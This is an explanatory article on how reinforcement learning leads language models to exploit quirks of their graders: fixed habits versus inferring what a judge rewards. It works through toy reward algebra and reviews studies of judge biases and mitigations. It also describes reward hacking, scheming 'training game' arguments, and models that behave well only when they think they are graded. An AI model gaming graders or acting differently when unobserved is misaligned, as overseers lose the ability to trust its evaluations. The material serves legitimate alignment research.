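# Fixed habits and grader reading: what models learn from the quirks of their graders

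## What is a grader quirk, and how can a model learn to satisfy it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, apply it after a first stage of training on text. The scorer, or grader, may be a person who compares two answers, a reward model (a second network that predicts such comparisons), a language model acting as judge, or a script that runs tests on a program. The main distinction in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), is between learned judges, which teach a model taste, and programs such as unit tests, which check an answer mechanically.

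No grader measures exactly what its designers want. A grader quirk is something the grader rewards although its designers did not intend it to count. For example, a judge meant to reward clear explanations may also give higher marks to long answers or a confident tone, and a test script meant to reward working software may pass a program that handles only the inputs in the test. Scores can then differ widely from what the designers wanted to measure. In one training run that Verma describes, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

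A judge might mark explanations for their content but, because of an accident in its own training, add two marks whenever the answer is a bulleted list. The model can learn to use bulleted lists to get the extra marks, even if nobody tells it about them.

### How training strengthens an attempt

Most current methods are policy-gradient algorithms. The policy is the model seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it can produce several different attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt ends in a score and is called an episode. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which is how much more reward it earned than the average attempt at that prompt. It then changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more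 likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as a number for how good the output was, multiplied by the direction in the weights that makes that output more likely.

The comparison with an average matters because eight marks may be a fine result on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), takes the average from a group of attempts at one question:

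advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers "Why does bread rise?" four times, twice correctly and twice with an error that costs two marks.

| Attempt | Content | List bonus | Score | Score minus average (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in prose | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct, as a list | 6 | 2 | 8 | +2 |
| One error, in prose | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| One error, as a list | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

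Dividing the last column by the standard deviation, about 1.4 here, rescales the values without changing their order. Without the bonus, both correct answers would have an advantage of +1 and both flawed ones −1. With it, the correct prose answer and the flawed list each have an advantage of 0, so training neither encourages the first nor penalises the second. The two lists average +1 and the two prose answers −1, the same gap as between the correct answers and the flawed ones, so this round of training favours lists as strongly as accuracy.

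GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt, including the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that current models usually write before the final answer. *TACO* (2026), a paper on models that call software tools, explains that training therefore reinforces a tool call whenever the attempt ends in a correct answer, whether or not the call helped. Training also penalises sound early reasoning if a later call spoils the result.

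The same holds for reasoning about the judge. If the model remarked in its chain of thought that judges tend to score lists higher and then wrote the correct list, training strengthens the remark along with the bullets; otherwise it strengthens only the bullets. Passages unrelated to the score appear in good and bad attempts alike, so over many rounds the updates that strengthen and weaken them roughly cancel. A remark about the judge becomes more common over time only to the extent that attempts containing it score better.

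Some algorithms assign credit more finely. PPO (proximal policy optimization), used in many early chat models, trains an extra network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each token, and *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps. Finer credit changes which words receive the reward, but it doesn't correct a grader that gives lists higher scores. Many recipes also penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, which should slow the growth of any new behaviour. Lambert notes, however, that many recipes for training reasoning now switch this penalty off.

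### Three policies with the same score

Suppose every training prompt begins with "Explain the following" and the judge with the list bonus scores every answer. The model could learn any of three policies.

A model that satisfies a grader's quirk might have a *fixed habit*, a behaviour it produces whatever the context reveals about the grader. Such a model writes lists whether the prompt is about bread, tax law or a letter of condolence. It might instead have a *cue-bound habit*, which a particular feature of the prompt triggers without any inference about who is grading. For example, the model writes a list when it sees "Explain the following" and otherwise writes as it did before. Or it might be *reading the grader*, which is short for evaluator-conditional reasoning. The model then infers, aloud or silently, what the present grader rewards and acts on that inference. It writes a list because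 the evidence suggests that this grader gives lists higher marks.

As long as the prompts and the judge stay the same, all three policies can produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so training has no basis for preferring one of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two older cases of models producing right outputs for the wrong reasons. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level, which is close to a fixed habit. A pneumonia classifier relied on a cue, having learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. These faults show only when the coin is moved or the X-rays come from somewhere else.

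We can also tell the policies apart in the list judge example by changing the evidence about the grader while keeping the task the same.

| Policy | Training prompt | Same judge, but the prompt lacks "Explain the following" | Training prompt, plus good evidence that the judge now marks lists down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | List | List | List |
| Cue-bound habit | List | Prose | List |
| Reading the grader | List | List | Prose |

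Building on this test, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They use a degree because few models will be pure cases, and they tie it to a context because the same model may rely on habits in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it works on a coding task.

The test is hard to run, partly because evidence about a grader can itself become a cue. If training prompts carried the label "Judge A" for a judge that favours lists and "Judge B" for one that favours prose, a model could memorise which response goes with which label. Swapping the labels would then change its behaviour without any inference about the judge. A description of an unfamiliar Judge C, whose preferences the model has to work out, gives much better evidence. A model that writes lists because readers find them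 useful, regardless of the judge, will also give the same answers as a grader-reading model whenever judge and readers agree, so the test has to include cases where they disagree. And a capable model may treat a stated preference as a trap and do whatever it thinks the examiner hopes to see. For that reason, Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs by training it further on documents, instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

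Searching a model's chain of thought for mentions of graders doesn't reliably show whether it is acting on beliefs about its grader or following a fixed habit. A network does a great deal of computation before it writes each token, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without putting them into words. They add that written reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to the action that follows. A model with a fixed habit could also write at length about its grader and then produce the list it would have written anyway.

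### The dispute and its background

Researchers debated whether reinforcement learning produces models that aim at reward before there was much evidence from large models. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it and need not become something the model pursues. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a machine each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the machine's routines for recognising and moving trash, and it strengthens thoughts about the button only if they were already guiding the machine's choices. In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. That is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, which make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters for the list judge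 because, if training makes lists more likely after a given prompt, either a habit or an inference inside the network could be producing them.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, is more pessimistic. It predicts that a capable model that understands how it is trained would learn to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intentions when they conflict with reward. Cotra argues that human evaluators hold some false beliefs, respond to charm and underrate slow or diffuse harms, so a policy that exploits these weaknesses outscores an honest one. On Cotra's account, more careful evaluators would only change which weaknesses are worth exploiting. An honest policy could at best tie with an exploitative one, and only if training contained no situation in which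 the model could see that dishonesty would earn more reward.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) called models that value a good score on the current episode for its own sake "reward-on-the-episode seekers", and distinguished them from schemers, which seek the score as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith compared reward-on-the-episode seekers to an engineer who works for good performance reviews and cares about the widgets only as far as they affect those reviews. Carlsmith thought it natural to take this possibility seriously, but held that the structure of training does not settle whether models turn out this way. Reading the grader is a broader notion, since it covers any model that acts on beliefs about its grader, whatever its motive.

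The claim here is narrower than any of these positions. It concerns a 2026 argument over whether recent models' persistent verbal tics and their gaming of coding tests are the same phenomenon. Under this claim, the answer depends on how much the graders vary. The first part of the claim is that constant quirks become habits. If every judge in training adds two marks for a list, the model can always include one, and it doesn't score any higher by working out what the judge rewards.

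When graders have different quirks, a model does better if it can tell which grader it faces. If one judge marks lists up, another marks them down and a test script ignores layout, no single format gets full marks from all three. Turner had allowed for something like this, since training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward on all of them, but each task-specific routine only on the tasks it fits. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect further training to favour tracking the grader, because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments.

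Neither half is true by definition. When the quirk is constant, a model that reads its grader also earns full marks, so training can favor a fixed habit only if the habit has some other advantage, such as being easier to learn. When quirks vary, a model with a set of habits, each triggered by a different cue, can score as well as one that reads its grader, provided that the prompts clearly show which grader is in use and the model has encountered each grader before.

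The difference matters most outside training. A habit of writing lists is annoying, and even a harmful habit tends to recur in much the same form, so people have a fair chance of catching it. A model that reads its grader may behave well because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model could also do well on safety evaluations, which are also graded, and that penalising its lapses might teach it only where it will be penalised.

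## When does reading the grader earn more reward than a fixed habit?

Training strengthens behavior that scores above average, so the claim about constant and varying quirks depends on how much reward each policy earns once it has finished learning. The illustrative model below compares these rewards using simple algebra and invented numbers. It leaves out the period before any habit has formed, when the comparison can come out differently.

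### A model with two kinds of grader

Graders may differ in how they score one feature of an answer, such as a bulleted list. In a share p of training episodes, the grader adds b to the score when the feature is present, and in the remaining 1 − p, it subtracts d. A model with the habit "always" puts the feature into every answer, and a model with the habit "never" leaves it out. A model that reads its grader uses the feature only when it infers that the current grader rewards it. This inference is right with probability q for either kind of grader, and making it lowers the reward by c per episode. The loss may come from a penalty on long reasoning, from running out of tokens before the end of the answer, or from errors that the extra reasoning introduces.

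Compared with an answer that lacks the feature, the average reward per episode is:

- never: 0
- always: pb − (1 − p)d
- reading: qpb − (1 − q)(1 − p)d − c

In the last line, qpb is the bonus from rewarding graders that the model identifies correctly, and (1 − q)(1 − p)d is the penalty from the other graders when the model mistakes them for rewarding ones. Subtracting the "always" line from the "reading" line shows that reading beats "always" when

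q(1 − p)d > (1 − q)pb + c

On the left are the penalties a reader avoids. On the right are the bonuses it misses through misidentification, plus the cost of reading. By the same steps, reading beats "never" when

qpb > (1 − q)(1 − p)d + c

Reading the grader has to pass both tests, because training could settle on either habit. The table shows five cases with b = 0.2 and c = 0.02.

| Case | p | d | q | Always | Never | Reading | Reading minus the better habit |
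|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders split evenly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Nine in ten reward the feature | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| All reward it | 1 | none | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Half reward it, half are indifferent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Even split, no cues | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

When the graders split evenly, the bonuses and penalties of "always" cancel out, and a reader earns more because it avoids most of the penalties. With these values of b, d, q and c, reading earns more than any fixed habit for any p between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, one of the habits is right often enough to earn more than reading.

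At p = 0.9, the reader's conclusions are right nine times in ten, but always assuming that the grader rewards lists is right just as often. When the reader concludes that it faces one of the rare graders that penalise lists, it is right only half the time. Acting on that conclusion therefore gains nothing, and the whole loss of 0.02 comes from the reading itself.

With a constant quirk (p = 1), half of the reader's loss is the reward it gives up by reading the grader, and half comes from wrongly inferring that the grader penalizes lists. A reader that had learned that no grader marks lists down would stop making that mistake. If reading also didn't reduce its reward, it would earn exactly what "always" earns, and training would neither build grader reading nor remove it. A constant quirk therefore gives a model no reason to start reading its grader, but a model that learned to do so elsewhere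 will stop only if reading reduces its reward.

When some graders are indifferent to lists, always writing a list earns more reward than reading the grader, because the list doesn't lower the reward from a grader that ignores it. This holds even though the graders vary and the reader can usually tell them apart. Reading would earn more only if d exceeded about 0.067, a third of the bonus. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a similar mixture among four language-model judges, of which three had a length bias and one, Skywork, did not. Using Skywork to grade some of the episodes would reduce the average reward for padding, but no grader would penalize it. The habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's chat models developed seems to be another example.

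Without cues (q = 0.5), the reader can only guess at the grader, and the attempt to read it reduces its reward. No policy can then fit its answer to the grader, so training rewards the fixed habit that does best on average, which is "always" if pb is larger than (1 − p)d and "never" if it is smaller. At p = 0.6, for example, "always" earns 0.04 and the reader earns nothing.

Training a reward model on people who disagree can also remove the variation between graders. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses preference data with "hidden context", such as a record of choices that omits who made them. It proves that the standard method ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. If 60% of raters prefer lists and 40% prefer prose, a reward model that cannot tell the raters apart will score lists higher on every prompt. The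 model in training then faces p = 1, even though the raters were divided. A large and varied pool of human raters therefore does not guarantee that the model in training faces varied graders.

### Disagreement, cues and stakes

Reading the grader earns more reward than a fixed habit only when some graders penalise what others reward, the input shows which grader is which, and the difference in score is large enough to outweigh the overhead of reading. If b and d both fall from 0.2 to 0.05 in the evenly split case, the gain before subtracting that overhead falls to 0.02, and reading does no better than a fixed habit.

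A footnote in *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay with a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, states two of these conditions. According to the essay, training always favours reward-seeking if the model is intelligent enough, can infer the reward function, and isn't penalised for long reasoning. In the terms used here, q is high and c is zero. One commenter asked for an explicit penalty for reasoning, arguing that if reasoning about reward only works on top of skills that each task requires anyway, training should develop those skills further rather than the reasoning. This objection is strongest when the quirk adds little reward compared with the task itself.

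Biologists have studied the same trade-off for much longer. An organism can develop one fixed form or adjust its form to its surroundings, which is called phenotypic plasticity. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, selection favours plasticity when conditions are highly uncertain and cues are highly informative, and a fixed form otherwise. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* likewise treats varied environments as necessary for plasticity, but whether it evolves depends on how reliable the cues are. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (2016) addresses the paradox that change can select both for and against learning. It separates how reliable a cue is from how certain the best response is, and accounts for what an organism gives up by learning.

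In the simulations of *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, plasticity disappeared when one environment was more likely and the cues were barely better than chance, much as in the p = 0.9 case. But fixed development evolved only in a narrow range of conditions, which is a reason not to expect fixed habits everywhere. Natural selection is not gradient descent, so these results are better evidence for the algebra than for how language models will behave.

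### How far real graders disagree

We need measurements to know whether actual judges meet the first condition. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the quirks of five language models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. In some pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other used plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer.

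| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five judges favour markdown, so the best policy under any mixture of them is to always use it. Readers' taste explains little of the judges' preference. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

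Reading the grader looks more promising for length, because some judges reward it and others penalize it. Suppose each judge scores a fifth of the episodes, and treat the preference scores as rewards. Then p is 0.6, the average bonus for length is 0.36 and the average penalty is 0.08. A model that always writes at length earns 0.184. A reader that always identifies the judge correctly and loses no reward by reading (q = 1, c = 0) earns 0.216, but with q = 0.9 and c = 0.02 it earns only 0.171, less than the habit. Preference scores are a crude stand-in for training reward, and newer judges may differ. Still, the calculation shows that always including a feature can be the best policy even when graders disagree about it, if those that penalize it do so only slightly.

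### A table of habits

Even where reading the grader earns more reward than both "always" and "never", it still has to earn more than a set of habits tied to cues in the prompt, one for each grader. For example, a model might write lists when the prompt mentions a style guide, prose when it asks for an email, and bare code when it comes with unit tests. *Physics of RL* describes the limiting case, in which a model memorises a good action for every training environment and never represents reward.

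*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, examines which patterns of thought training will strengthen, given the behaviour they cause. The essay considers it highly plausible that training has few enough incentives for a patchwork of motivations to do about as well as anything else. If developers use one fixed reward model, some test cases and little else, one motivation for each would be enough.

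For familiar graders, the table is the better policy. If it identifies them as reliably as a reader does, but without the reasoning, it earns 0.08 per episode in the evenly split case, compared with 0.06 for reading. According to the essay, speed should likewise favour rules that apply only in particular contexts.

A table of graders' preferences becomes harder to learn as the number of graders grows. If each grader has its own preference on 20 features, ten graders require 200 entries and a thousand require 20,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that policy-gradient training supplies about one bit of information per episode, because the model learns only from the advantage. One run in that study, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, therefore supplied about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero,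 an early reasoning model, had 5.3 million episodes. Either run supplied enough information for 20,000 yes-or-no entries, though most of it has to go towards learning the task.

Experience with each grader is scarce. If those 320,000 attempts are divided evenly among the graders, half of the attempts contain a given feature, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, then an estimate of the feature's bonus from n attempts has a standard error of 1/√n.

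| Graders | Entries for 20 features | Attempts per grader | Standard error of the estimated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 32,000 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 320 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 32 | 0.18 |

With a thousand graders, a bonus of 0.2 is still clearly larger than the noise. With ten thousand, each grader scores only one group of attempts at one problem, and the bonus is about as large as the error in estimating it. Training doesn't calculate such estimates, but the same noise affects its updates. Learning is easier when many graders share a preference and a cue that predicts it. If ten thousand test scripts all ignore layout, the model can learn a single rule for whenever there is a test script. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of distinct preferences that no shared cue predicts.

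The table takes more resources when there are many graders, but it can still work. It fails only when a grader is unfamiliar and the cues it shares with familiar graders are misleading. The table then has no useful entry, so the model must either fall back on a default or infer what the grader rewards.

Suppose a share u of the episodes go to such graders, again with an even split. The table earns nothing on those episodes, so it averages 0.08(1 − u) per episode. Reading averages 0.06 whatever the value of u, so it earns more than the table when u exceeds a quarter. A model could also use the table for graders it knows and read only the new ones, which earns more than either policy alone whenever u is between 0 and 1. *The behavioral selection model* allows for this mixture, since a model that pursues reward can still use fast rules in familiar settings. Reading can therefore add reward even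 when unfamiliar graders are rare, but the incentive is slight, since at u = 0.05 reading them adds only 0.003 per episode.

The essay predicts that this pressure will eventually favour general motivations. Each time a model meets a new environment where none of its rules fits but it knows what would score well, training strengthens the broader motivation that led it to the right action. The essay compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. This argument holds only if the model already knows what would score well, which is hard to know when a quirk is arbitrary. The model also learns a separate rule for any grader that returns often enough, so reading the grader keeps its advantage only if new graders keep arriving.

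Training on thousands of different rubrics can still expose a model to one constant set of grader quirks. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each one. Most such criteria describe a good answer to the prompt, so a model can meet them by doing the task well. The same judge applies every rubric, so any quirks it has carry over from prompt to prompt.

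### Changing the graders

Removing a quirk sets b and d to zero. Habits then earn nothing and reading no longer lowers reward, so only this change removes the incentive for both. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to do this by repairing defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. But designers must first find the quirk in every grader that has it. Repairing only half of the judges that favour lists produces the case with indifferent graders, where the "always" habit still earns 0.10.

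Balancing a judge that favours lists with another that marks them down moves p from 1 to 0.5 and removes the reward for the habit. But if the prompts reveal which judge is grading, it also creates a gain of 0.06 for reading the grader. A developer could therefore remove the habit while teaching the model to look for its grader. Subtracting the bonus from the first judge's scores avoids this problem.

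Hiding the cue lowers q. In the evenly split case, once q falls to 0.6, reading the grader no longer earns more reward than a compromise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) introduces this kind of hidden variation by ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Since the model can't see which criteria remain, training favours doing reasonably well on all of them. The same judge still applies the criteria, though, and dropping some at random does not hide its general preferences. *Rubric Dropout* defines reward hacking as catering to those preferences, and tests for it by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. In other settings the cue itself is hard to hide. For example, a model can infer from a programming problem that a test script will probably grade its answer, even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

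When graders agree closely, a model earns little reward from telling them apart. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found very close agreement when judges marked open-ended exam questions with a rubric and an official answer. The judge's identity accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores, and replacing the whole panel with its cheapest members changed an answer's score by 0.019 on average, about the size of c in the examples above. Without the rubric and the official answer, reliability collapsed and scores rose. Even when judges agree, any error they share becomes a constant quirk.

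Averaging several judges on every episode has a similar effect. RaRE, a method from *Judging the Judges* (2026, not Soumik's similarly titled paper), replaces a single training judge with a panel. Each answer then receives the blended reward pb − (1 − p)d, so identifying any one judge doesn't help the model. Averaging cancels opposed quirks but not shared ones. A plain average of Soumik's five judges would still favour markdown by 0.53 and length by 0.18. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a panel can share a preference for verbosity or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation can expose its common blind spots. Another version of RaRE gives more weight to confident judges, which would help only if biased judges were less confident.

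Printing the rubric in the prompt has the opposite effect. It pushes q towards 1 and c towards 0 for every preference the rubric states, so adapting to the grader earns more reward than "always" even when nine in ten graders agree (0.18 against 0.16). It doesn't reveal quirks that the designers never wrote down. Following a printed rubric isn't necessarily a fault, since the rubric is then part of the instructions. *The behavioral selection model* describes developers who deliberately change the instructions to match what training rewards, so that a model can earn full marks by following them. Højmark and colleagues say that this technique, inoculation prompting, helps in part but can still generalise badly.

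A model may also come to depend on seeing the criteria in its prompt. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) introduced RuscaRL, which shows the model some of the criteria during training and gradually withdraws them. Hou and colleagues used RuscaRL to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it with no criteria in the prompt. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 64.9 before training to 42.8. Its score on a chat benchmark improved, and its average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 57.1 to 58.9, but ordinary rubric training, which never showed the criteria, reached an average of 67.2.

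Hou and colleagues attribute such drops to the method's use of one group average for guided and unguided attempts, which distorts the advantages of the unguided ones. A model that had learned to look for the criteria would also do worse without them, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their method keeps the guided attempts out of the average and trains the model to produce the best guided attempts from the original prompt, without the criteria. With this method, the same model averaged 70.5.

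## How do habits and grader reading compete while a model is being trained?

Once a model always satisfies a constant quirk, such as a grader's preference for lists, reading the grader can't earn it any more reward. But a model doesn't begin training with that habit. While it is still learning to write lists, attempts that include reasoning about the grader may produce lists more often than other attempts. If they do, training strengthens the reasoning along with the habit of writing lists.

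### The early advantage

Suppose a judge gives one mark for a bulleted list and nothing for prose. At the start, 5% of the model's attempts include reasoning about what the judge likes, and 80% of these end in a list. Only 10% of the other attempts do. The average score is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

so attempts with reasoning have an average advantage of +0.665 and the others −0.035. Although the quirk never varies, training makes reasoning about the judge more common.

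Training also builds the habit. In 1,000 attempts, the model reasons about the judge and then produces a list 40 times, and produces a list without that reasoning 95 times. Each list has an advantage of +0.865, so about 70% of the reinforcement for lists goes to attempts without reasoning about the judge. Once attempts without reasoning also end in a list 80% of the time, reasoning has no advantage. If reasoning also lowers the score by 0.02, its advantage becomes slightly negative, about −0.019 when 5% of attempts include it.

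The longer the habit takes to form, the further the reasoning spreads in the meantime. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with a simplified rule in which each update multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage. If we assume a step size of 0.1, the initial gap of 0.7 between the two kinds of attempt raises the odds of reasoning by about 7% per round under this rule. The table assumes that the gap shrinks steadily to zero as the habit forms, and that reasoning lowers the score by 0.02 from then on.

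| Rounds until the habit catches up | Attempts with reasoning at that point | Further rounds until reasoning is back to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 175 |
| 50 | 23% | 875 |
| 100 | 64% | 1,750 |
| 200 | 98% | 3,500 |

A simple habit, such as adding bullets, probably forms quickly and leaves the model with little reasoning about its grader. That reasoning has more time to spread when the grader's quirk is harder to satisfy.

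An appendix to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a constant quirk. The researchers added half a standard deviation of reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely", and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with and without a chain of thought for 100 steps. The thinking models exploited the bonus sooner, but both kinds ended up using the word in nearly every answer. This is consistent with reasoning giving a temporary lead, but it doesn't establish that the models were reasoning about the reward, because a chain of thought could speed up learning in other ways.

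*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked the order in which reasoning and behaviour appear when a model trains on a flawed measure of success. Signs that the model recognised the measure passed a fixed threshold at about step 47, and reasoning about how to exploit it did so at about step 103. Exploitation became frequent roughly sixty steps later. This order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the exploitation. About a third of the knowledge of the exploit that direct probes uncovered was missing from the chain of thought, so counting only attempts with written reasoning may understate how many involve reading the grader.

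The early advantage also depends on the model correctly guessing what the judge rewards. If the model reasoned that the judge prefers plain prose, only 5% of those attempts might end in a list, their advantage would be −0.0475, and training would suppress the reasoning from the start.

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses loan-approval experiments that show both outcomes. A model plays a loan officer and is rewarded for following a rule it isn't told. Training made the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had at first tended to produce the right answer, and less often if using it had tended to produce the wrong one. For example, if the rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income, a model that considers income will usually reject the people it should approve. Many grader quirks are just as hard to guess. A model that reasons about its grader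 has no reason to suspect that the grader favors answers that mention goblins, so the reasoning doesn't help it earn more reward at first.

### Does the reasoning fade?

Once the advantage reaches zero, training removes the reasoning only if the reasoning lowers the model's reward, and only slowly if the reduction is small. In the table, a model that took 100 rounds to form its habit needs another 1,750 rounds to return to where it began, and developers may end training long before then.

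In the loan experiments, the model kept writing out its reasoning even after it had learned to do much of the computation without writing it down. After training, it followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned before answering. When the experimenters forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original prompt, and in 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The essay attributes the remaining loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format, though the written reasoning may still have been contributing to accuracy. In the essay's account, written and silent reasoning compete for reward during training, and whatever mixture of the two exists when training converges stays in place.

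The amount of unnecessary reasoning can increase during training. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Words associated with checking became more common both before and after the correct answer first appeared. Checking after that point can't help the model find the answer, but it occurs in attempts that succeed.

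A model can also learn to reason about its circumstances, such as where its prompts come from, when its grader stays constant. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on creative writing with a single reward model. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The model might infer something about what its grader likes from the forum's name, or the name might simply have appeared in attempts that scored well for other reasons.

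A length penalty should make leftovers disappear sooner. One commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected strong pressure towards short reasoning to remove most of these leftovers, and the essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work.

Training can change a model even when the average advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues gave models random rewards, so no response had a higher expected advantage than any other. Training still made the models' outputs less varied because of clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the same thing happens after a habit catches up with grader reading, training could keep moving the model towards whichever response is already more common.

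Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reasoning a model never needs during training might atrophy. This is compatible with the loan experiments if the model keeps writing the reasoning text after the computation behind it no longer affects the answer.

### A toy model of the race

*Physics of RL* represents this competition with a small mathematical model. It sorts each attempt according to whether it contains reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward that then guides what the model does. In every environment, or type of training task, it follows the share of attempts with reward-seeking, the average reward of those attempts (the reward-seeking skill) and the average reward of the rest (the local skill). By definition,

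average reward = share × reward-seeking skill + (1 − share) × local skill

The skill gap is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill. In the list example, the share of attempts that use reward-seeking starts at 0.05 and the gap at 0.7. Each skill improves only through its own attempts, at a rate that depends on what the essay calls its learnability. The local skill therefore gets 95% of the practice at first. If reward-seeking spreads, the local skill gets less practice and improves more slowly, which helps reward-seeking keep its early lead. Both skills have the same ceiling, so the model could eventually earn full reward with or without reward-seeking.

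In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over even if its initial share is very small, provided its skill starts out higher than the local skill and the local skill doesn't improve too fast. It can also take over without that initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough to pull ahead soon. Otherwise, the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, as would happen with a list quirk that a model learns in ten rounds.

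The essay then adds more environments and lets learning transfer between them. Practice in one environment can make the model reason about reward more often in another, and can improve either skill there. If all environments are alike, adding more has the same effect as speeding up learning in one, and whatever transfers best speeds up the most. More environments therefore favour reward-seeking when the skill of acting on reasoning about reward transfers very well. They also favour it when that skill and the tendency to reason about reward transfer about equally well, if reward-seeking starts with a positive gap or its skill already improves quickly.

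The table above can illustrate why the number of environments matters. If the habit takes ten rounds to form, reasoning about the grader rises only from 5% to 7% in one environment. But suppose the model has to learn a separate habit in each environment, while every increase in reasoning about the grader carries over fully to the others. The increases then compound, and with nine environments, more than half of all attempts include such reasoning.

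*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking starts with a positive skill gap and transfers well, and that local skills hardly transfer at all. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and each tenfold reduction in its starting share multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor.

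That relation depends on the update rule. With the multiplicative rule behind the table, a tenfold reduction in the starting rate adds only six or seven environments, so a model that starts at 0.05% instead of 5% needs 22 environments instead of nine. In both calculations, a model with a lower starting rate needs more variety, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much a real model would need.

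The essay also covers a less uniform version, in which environments differ in their starting shares and learnabilities, and transfer weakens as environments become less alike. Critical diversity still behaves in much the same way, as long as reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

The toy model has no penalty for reward-seeking. The commenter who asked for one also pointed out that reward-seeking may be an easier way to reach the same reward if local skills take effort to learn and don't transfer. In the list example, a penalty of 0.02 hardly affects the early competition, when the gap is 0.7, and matters mainly for whether the reasoning lasts.

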